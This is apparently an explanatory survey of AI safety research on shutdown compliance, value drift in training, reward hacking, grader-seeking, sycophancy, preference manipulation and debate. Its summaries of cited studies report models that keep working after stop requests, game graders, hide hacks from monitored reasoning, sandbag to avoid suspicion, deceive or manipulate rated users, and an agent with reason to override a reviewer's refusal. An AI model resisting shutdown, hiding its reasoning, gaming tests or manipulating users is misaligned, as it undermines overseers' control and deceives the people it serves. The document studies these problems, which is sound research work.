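The main objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will treat tampering with the shutdown button differently once someone has asked it to stop, so Thornley's sixth assumption fails.

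Thornley argued that training agents to dislike tampering would be difficult. Thorstad answers that developers would need to do this only if the agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore warnings, and that the theorem does not show they would be.

Thorstad is right that a request can change what an agent should do. How much depends on how far the agent trusts the person making the request, and the off-switch example suggests that this trust may not be justified. After a refusal from the tired reviewer, who refuses 5% of bad actions and 3% of good ones, an action still has about a 71% chance of being good and is worth about +1.2 on average. An agent that wanted only what was best for the person would therefore have a reason to override the refusal. This is a bigger problem for everyday interruptions than for the extreme case Thorstad discusses, because an urgent warning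 of catastrophe is stronger evidence than a click on "deny".

Thorstad also criticises a second theorem, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). It concerns an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. The theorem treats every goal that fits the agent's training as equally likely. Any goal that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the value of shutdown with the value of another state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, but favours carrying on if the agent cares enough about the distant future. With nine such states, at most one in ten of the goals that fit the training would favour shutdown.

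Thorstad objects that training affects how models behave in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal is not likely to steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Current models also generalise from what they have learned, so the goals are not equally likely. This is a convincing reason to reject the theorem's probabilities, but it does not show that models will generalise well to shutdown requests. Thorstad accepts that more practice with such requests during training might make models safer.

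The objection to Thornley's training method is that it reduces performance too much. Longer runs are often better because the agent can get more done, and a neutral agent gives up some of that benefit by choosing the short run half the time. If the short run offers 2 coins and the long run 4, a neutral agent averages 3, while an agent that always chooses the long run collects 4. If the long run offers 100, the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost this way has no limit. With two lengths, though, the average loss can never exceed half of what the better run offers, because the agent still chooses that run half the time.

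Cullen and colleagues reply that they deliberately accept this loss, because an agent that prefers longer runs is liable to resist shutdown. They also report that the gridworld agents with the new reward scored 11% to 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents when tested on new grids, and learned about as quickly. But they measure usefulness only by how well an agent does for the run length it has chosen, which leaves out the loss Thorstad describes. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

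### Do recent models stop when people tell them to?

In some experiments, language models have kept working on a task after being told they were about to be shut down. Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude too much from the most comprehensive of these studies. The models would have done no harm by carrying on. It was one study of one task. Once the researchers told the models to accept shutdown, most of the remaining failures came from one of the thirteen models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested.

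A larger test from October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), answers some of these concerns. It took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and checked whether a model stopped or carried on. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: two of programming and command-line tasks, and one of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, making 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an authorised operator sent the request. The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

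| Model | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | SWE-chat (real sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% on the programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the real sessions. Most recent models therefore stop almost every time when they can confirm who is asking. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary training already makes models strongly resistant to shutdown. But the study did not reward any model for avoiding interruptions, so it cannot show what effect further training with that incentive would have.

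In an earlier, smaller set of tests on the first two collections, the request arrived as plain text with no signature to check, and the models complied much less often. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 failed 23% of the time, compared with 0% in the later tests, and Qwen failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 11.7%. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because an unsigned message telling an agent to stop could come from an attacker.

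## Do a model's values stay the same while it is trained?

Biyani and colleagues ran their shutdown tests on particular versions of seven models. If a developer trains one of these models further, even just to make it better at mathematics, the new version may respond differently to a request to stop. An approval therefore covers only the version that people tested, and they have to repeat their checks as training continues.

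Suppose developers look for value drift by giving two checkpoints the same 200 jobs, each involving files that the agent might delete. The earlier checkpoint asks for permission in 180 jobs and the later one in 140. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the behaviour has changed, but the values behind it may not have. The later checkpoint may be better at recognising temporary files that nobody needs, and so have less reason to ask. Or it may have detected that the jobs are tests and the files are fake.

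Developers can check whether the agent has only become more skilful by adding jobs in which the files obviously matter, since a merely more skilful agent will still ask about those. Ruling out that the model recognised the test is harder, because it might recognise any further test too.

A change in the style of answers can also look like a change in values. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model choose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. The current checkpoint answered the same 62 questions every 50 steps of a 600-step run. The untrained model always denied having feelings, while many later checkpoints claimed to have them. But many of the trained models often answered "yes" to any question, so Zhong also examined the results without the models that said yes too often. A few control questions whose correct answer is "no" would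 detect this bias.

Zhong repeated the experiment 60 times. The runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, yet the resulting models had very different personalities. Letting a model reward itself is unusual and probably exaggerates the differences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that test results from one training run will hold for the next run of the same recipe.

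Repeated checks also take up human attention. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, or 2,750 answers per checkpoint. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 46 hours to read the answers from each checkpoint. The researchers had GPT-4o classify them instead, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 100, with 92% agreement. If the classifier makes the same mistakes at every checkpoint, they partly cancel out when researchers subtract one result from another. But if answers at a later checkpoint express opinions more subtly, the classifier may misclassify them more often, and those new mistakes will look like drift.

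### Which stage of training sets a model's values?

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue a vast amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training, such as RLHF, comes next and uses people's choices between pairs of answers. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as passing a set of software tests.

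Bhatia and colleagues followed four small models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For the first stage, they compared WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, with Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by another model. In one of the models, training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. This is probably because WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to refuse or stay neutral. Developers who chose WildChat for its realistic conversations would also have passed on this tendency.

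The change also came early. The paper measures "drift time", the fraction of a training stage that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest point. Drift time for neutral answers was 0.09 in the model trained on WildChat. In a run of 10,000 steps, the drift would have been nearly complete by step 900, and a team that first tested halfway through would have missed it.

Some of this early movement might not be a change in values. A model fresh from pretraining has not yet been trained to answer questions, and learning to do so could account for part of the change. But that can't explain why the two datasets moved the same model in different directions, since both teach it to answer.

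Preference training did less, according to Bhatia and colleagues. They compared three methods on the same data. PPO first trains a reward model and then adjusts the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The second term keeps the model from changing too much, and β sets how strongly it does so. DPO learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, but still compares the model with its starting point. SimPO drops that comparison. The table shows how each method changed the average probability of a supportive answer.

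| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems too strong. SimPO shifted answers about climate change by more than the 0.15 that they count as value drift when Alpaca caused it. SimPO also raised the probability of a supportive answer more than the other methods did on every topic, perhaps because nothing in its formula ties the model to its starting point. The direction of the change also depended on the method. On climate change, PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned them into opposed ones, raising the probability of an opposed answer by 0.10.

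The explanation for the smaller effects is more convincing. In standard preference data, the chosen and rejected answers usually express much the same values, because people were choosing the clearer or more helpful answer, so the model learns little about values from the choice. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training did reshape the model's stances.

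A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini. Most of its safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

### How narrow training can have broad effects

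Developers often fine-tune a finished model for one purpose. If the training examples contain a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model may start to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone who tested only the model's coding would miss it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. A model may answer some test questions well and others badly, so a short list of questions can make it look better or worse aligned than it is. The researchers found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might be able to use this to choose the most revealing questions in advance. Changing the pace of learning looked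 less useful. The researchers tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. A coding model that learns to make the tests pass without fixing the program might also behave worse outside coding. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models applied such shortcuts to new tasks and other models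 could learn them too. The shortcuts became more frequent as models became more capable.

One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable there. Taking it is then no longer disobedient, so the model is less likely to learn disobedience that carries over into other work. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

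Good behaviour can also spread beyond what was trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits, and found improvements across dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains extended to subjects outside the training and held up when testers put the model under pressure. Even when the effects are good, their breadth means that people have to test far more than the behaviour they set out to change.

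### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a kind of drift that is hard to see in ordinary behaviour. A model may aim to do what its developers want, or it may aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its work. These two kinds of model behave differently only when the grader's scoring conflicts with what the developers want.

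The researchers created such conflicts by changing what a model believed. They made two copies of a saved checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model could keep an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete the work.

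The first copy should break fewer promises than the second if the checkpoint follows OpenAI's leadership, and more if it follows the grader. The checkpoints came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
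|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before reading any documents, but its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that some honest behaviour in such a model depends on its belief that honesty scores well. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, possibly because they mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

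The researchers found the same trend with preferences that have no moral content, such as whether code should use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

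Reward hacking strengthened the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a separate open model, and 86 in versions of it that other people had trained to cheat on tests.

The main doubt is how widely this applies. The o3 run left out safety training, which might have changed the result, and the promise test compares only two checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

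The studies measured different things, which may be why reinforcement learning changed o3 so much even though supervised fine-tuning explained most of what Bhatia and colleagues and Google DeepMind saw. A model's opinion on immigration does little to help it pass software tests, so there is no particular reason for training on those tests to change that opinion. Knowing what the grader checks, however, can help the model in every task.

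### Why a trait spreads

A toy calculation shows how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody chose. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader wants in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts score 0.7 on average, while the others score 0.5. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its score, the new share is:

(0.20 × 0.7) ÷ (0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.14 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 26%

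After ten rounds it is 88%. The developers may never have directly rewarded thinking about the grader. It spread because it occurred alongside high scores, and it would also have spread if it had only accompanied another habit that raised scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace largely qualitative arguments about how models drift in training with measurements. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a bad trait, they could change that pressure instead of punishing the trait afterwards.

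One such pressure may come from the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer splits 10,000 training attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task, a habit that works in only one kind has 1,000 attempts in which to prove useful. With 1,000 kinds of task, it has just 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts either way, so it gains an advantage as the tasks become more varied. In the toy model, even a strategy that is very rare at the start can take over if the training is diverse enough.

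Variety should also help a model learn to do what the user intended, though, because that is a general strategy too. Which of the two strategies the model learns probably depends on how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Developers would normally correct unwanted behavior by adding more varied examples, but this is less reliable here because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that predicts its graders correctly will score well on those too.

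### User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update

Users can also be graders. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company combines several reward signals in training, such as rewards for correct, safe and helpful answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

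For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model's behaviour before release generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had also tested each change to the training separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the sycophancy seems to have come from combining them.

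Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. This was weak evidence, because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had begun to reward. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

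OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics are good. These changes would probably catch the same fault again, but they are less certain to catch a different one, as the company accepts that its tests won't catch everything.

### When correction hides the drift

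Developers can penalise a bad habit once they notice it, but the penalty applies only when the habit is detected. A model can therefore avoid the penalty either by dropping the habit or by becoming harder to catch.

Overseers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

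Suppose a sample contained 100 hacks at the start and, after the same 26% rise, 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left out would have grown from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would conclude that hacking had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%. Someone who searched for the words alone would see an even bigger fall.

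In a comparable Google run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning it. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the same kind of mistake has happened at full scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company.

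Leaving a model's reasoning out of the scoring may not stop training from changing that reasoning. In the toy experiments in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. They did not penalise its reasoning, but the admission disappeared from there too.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem without penalising hacks. Their method, GRAFT, described in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, lets the model learn from the hacks that a monitor detects, but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They remove those parameters after training. This can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, presumably because the model stored much of what it learned about hacking in those parameters.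 So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

### What repeated tests can miss

Giving every checkpoint the same tasks works well for common behaviour that somebody thought to measure. For example, the shift towards neutral answers on immigration was large and easy to see.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If an agent passes 300 out of 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be a little over 1%, which would mean about seven failures in an overnight job of 600 actions. Small changes are also hard to detect. If one checkpoint fails 5 of 200 tests and the next fails 10, the rate may have doubled, but chance could easily explain the difference. A team with limited time would do better to run many tests on the few actions that could cause serious damage than a handful on everything.

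Tests also become less informative when developers use them to choose what to release. If a team saves 20 checkpoints and picks the one with the best honesty score, it may pick the one that is best at recognising honesty tests. Developers should therefore set aside some tests that they don't use for training or for choosing a checkpoint.

Current models may recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal the test. In some examples, the model identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with users or OpenAI's leadership instead. In one, it said it should choose the users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often this happens. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained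 unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The score alone would not have revealed the cheating or the attempt to hide it.

Measurements of a model's internal activity may reveal traits that its answers no longer show. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. The first model learned from text about owls, and its successors learned only from numbers that an earlier model had generated. The share of answers to the test questions that showed the preference fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. The reading from a probe, which looks for a pattern inside the model associated with the trait, weakened much less and was still positive on every question. However, the researchers knew they were looking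 for owls. Nobody at OpenAI had built a release test for sycophancy, and a probe for it would also have required someone to think of looking for it in advance.

Since some drift will get past any set of tests, developers also need a way to reverse it. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o by monitoring the model's behavior during its first two days of use. It reduced the problem the same night by changing the system prompt, then restored the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. The company could do this because it still had a checkpoint it trusted. If the drift had begun several versions earlier, the previous version would have had the same fault.

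## What if people's values change too?

When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it also went back to the human judgements behind that version. A rollback like this works only as long as people still agree with those judgements.

A reward model is a record of choices that people made during a particular period. Training usually fits the model's scores to those choices with this formula:

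chance of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. The formula allows for people who choose inconsistently, because it predicts only how likely each choice is. But it has no term for time, so a reward model trained in January will still apply January's preferences in June.

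Suppose a company asks an engineer how often a coding agent should ask for approval before deleting files, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The engineer says 80 in January and 30 in June. If the engineer has no settled view and picks a different number each time, the difference is noise, and the company should average the answers, which gives 55. If the team has started making hourly backups, so that a wrong deletion takes only minutes to undo, the engineer has changed their mind for a good reason, and the company should update to 30. But the agent may have asked about so many trivial files that the engineer wants it to stop. In that case the agent caused the change, and the company should discount the June answer, make the agent ask better questions, and survey the engineer again. The company can't distinguish these cases from the two numbers alone, so it has to find out why the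 answers differ.

### How often do people change their answers?

In their kidney study, published in November 2025, Keswani and colleagues measured how much people's moral choices vary within days. They analysed responses from 404 members of the public who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart. In each session, people made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them.

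When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when they found the choice difficult and when they weighed many features at once, so carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistency.

Keswani and colleagues then trained a small model for each person to predict that person's choices. For the 153 people whose repeated answers and overall pattern of choices were both less stable than average, the models were wrong 16 percentage points more often than for the 147 people who were more stable on both measures. A single model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it was less accurate for every group.

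They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. Based on the fitted trend, the accuracy of a model trained on the first session fell over the next four sessions by about 4 points for the unstable group and about 2 points for the stable group. The decline was not statistically significant in one of the four tests on the unstable group. Over a week or so, old answers were a smaller problem than answers that were hard to predict in the first place. Larger changes of mind may take months, and the study was too short to observe them.

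The choices also didn't show why people changed. Those who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better.

People's more ordinary judgements can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of pairs. This rose to 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences for their reward model.

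If all of this disagreement were noise, asking again would help a lot. If each answer matches the person's settled preference 80% of the time, two answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The majority of three answers would then match that preference about 90% of the time, but the person would have to answer each question three times.

Averaging works less well when errors lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had misread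 the task in 4. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

In a second dataset, about harmful requests, less consistent people rated the requests 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't settle whether excluding the least consistent people would produce a better reward model.

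### When a system can change what people want

Influence by the AI system is a different kind of problem, because the system may gain from it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this out formally. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed way of scoring actions. They add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action affects both the next situation and the next value of θ. If people score each action as they feel at the time, the system maximises:

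total reward = (score of action 1 under θ₁) + (score of action 2 under θ₂) + …

The system can raise this total by doing what the person wants, or by changing θ so that the person wants what it does.

In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking such material and scores it −100. Seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If leaving him alone is always worth 0, the totals over two days are:

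| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracies on both days | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −200 | 0 |
| Bob after the first day | +200 | 0 |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone if judged by his earlier preferences, but show him conspiracies on both days if judged by his later ones. Scoring each day by his preferences at the time gives a tie after two days, but a third day adds another 100 and makes converting him the better policy.

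Retraining doesn't necessarily solve this. If the company asks Bob again after his conversion, he will say that he wants more conspiracies, and the new reward model will lock in the change. Always using his original preferences has drawbacks too. For instance, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that someone started with.

Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, since converting him becomes worthwhile only from the third day. But a shortsighted system has a stronger incentive to use clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

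Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. Their most careful rule requires every version of the person to consider the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets that requirement. They also point out that nobody can tell from the scores alone whether influence is bad, because the same scores could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Their comparison uses small invented examples and no human data, so it can show that a rule fails in some cases, but not how often it would fail.

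In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to influence the people who rate it. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in gullible users while giving other users proper advice, even when only 2% of users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong.

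The safeguards were only partly effective. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers chose situations in which manipulation would earn good ratings, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit the people who rate it, but not that such a model would change what real people want in the long run.

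### Who would measure an AI system's influence?

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, accepts that AI systems will influence people and tries to limit how they do it. The limits come from meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. Someone may enjoy short videos, for example, but not want to become a person who can't finish a book. A system may try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits:

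- It should avoid setting the person's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

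The third limit compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes very little. The gap must stay below a maximum at every step, and the gaps must add up to no more than a set budget. Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracies would have stayed at 10 out of 100 under the baseline, but a recommender system raises it to 12, 15 and 20 over three weeks. The gaps are 2, 5 and 10, which add up to 17. Either a maximum gap of 8 or a total budget of 15 would rule this out.

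*Constructive Alignment* describes the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could reach it in the first week. The formula's sum also counts a lasting change again every week. For example, a recommendation that gives someone a permanent taste for opera, with a gap of 4 points, uses up a budget of 100 in 25 weeks, even if the system never influences them again.

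Looking back would not protect Bob either, because by then he would be a conspiracy theorist and would approve of the change. The limits on influence and false beliefs would have to protect him, and both limits depend on good measurements.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so in *Constructive Alignment* the system infers them from what people do and say. The system therefore also supplies the evidence about whether it has obeyed its restrictions. Its developer could check, but may earn more when users become more attached to the product. The users know themselves best, but the system may already have influenced them.

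Outside researchers could compare randomly assigned groups of people with and without the system. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study of this kind from before the 2018 US election, in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Such a trial measures the average effect on a group, so it could miss harm to a small minority, such as the gullible users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Measuring the effect on one person is harder, because people change some of their answers within days anyway.

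Somebody also has to choose the baseline. For a tutoring system, a human tutor may be a fairer comparison than no teaching. For a person with an addiction, a baseline without intervention would treat the addiction as the state to preserve. *Constructive Alignment* does not specify the baseline, the limits or how to measure distance. It is a mathematical sketch, with no tests on people or on a working system.

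### When should developers update a model?

The case for frequent updates is that a model can otherwise keep serving wishes people no longer have. The online essay *static vs dynamic alignment* gives the example of an AI babysitter told to stop children's arguments. The parents later decide that constructive arguments are good for the children. A babysitter that aims at whatever the parents currently want will adapt, while one that learned the original goal will keep stopping every argument. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) similarly argue that systems should adapt as societies change, for instance when people begin to care more about the environment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines alignment itself as an ongoing process between people and AI systems.

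These are arguments about what systems should do, and none of the three works tests a way of doing it. Testing would be difficult because testers would have to fake a change of mind convincingly. As *static vs dynamic alignment* points out, both babysitters behave identically until the parents change their minds.

A new request is not always a reason for a model to update its estimate of a person's values. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and then asks it to order some. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation at a manager's request. A model would be wrong to infer from this that the employee no longer cares about honesty.

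Frequent updates also make a model follow noise. Suppose again that each answer matches a person's settled preference 80% of the time. A model that follows the latest answer is right 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the last three is right about 90% of the time. But if the person really changes their mind, the majority will reflect the new preference only 30% of the time after one new answer and 70% after two. Waiting for more answers therefore makes most sense for preferences that change slowly, and less sense where following an outdated preference could do serious harm.

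Fresh feedback takes money and effort to collect. A session in the kidney study took about 22 minutes and paid $12 an hour, so 60 answers cost about $4.40. Getting people to come back was harder. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Developers could train continuously on ratings from ordinary users, which are free and arrive constantly, but the model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to manipulate this kind of feedback. Developers also have to test the model for drift again after every update.

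Keswani and colleagues note that training methods which give more weight to recent choices suit real changes of mind, while methods which tolerate noisy choices suit random variation. Developers therefore need to know which they are dealing with, and the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. An engineer who mentions the new hourly backups gives the company a reason it can check. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, especially if the system influenced them.

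## Does debate help a weaker judge find the truth?

A person who reviews an agent's work alone has to find a fault before they can decide what to do about it. In debate, a second AI system looks for the fault, and the person only has to judge whether it is real. Irving and colleagues set out the procedure in 2018:

1. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
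3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
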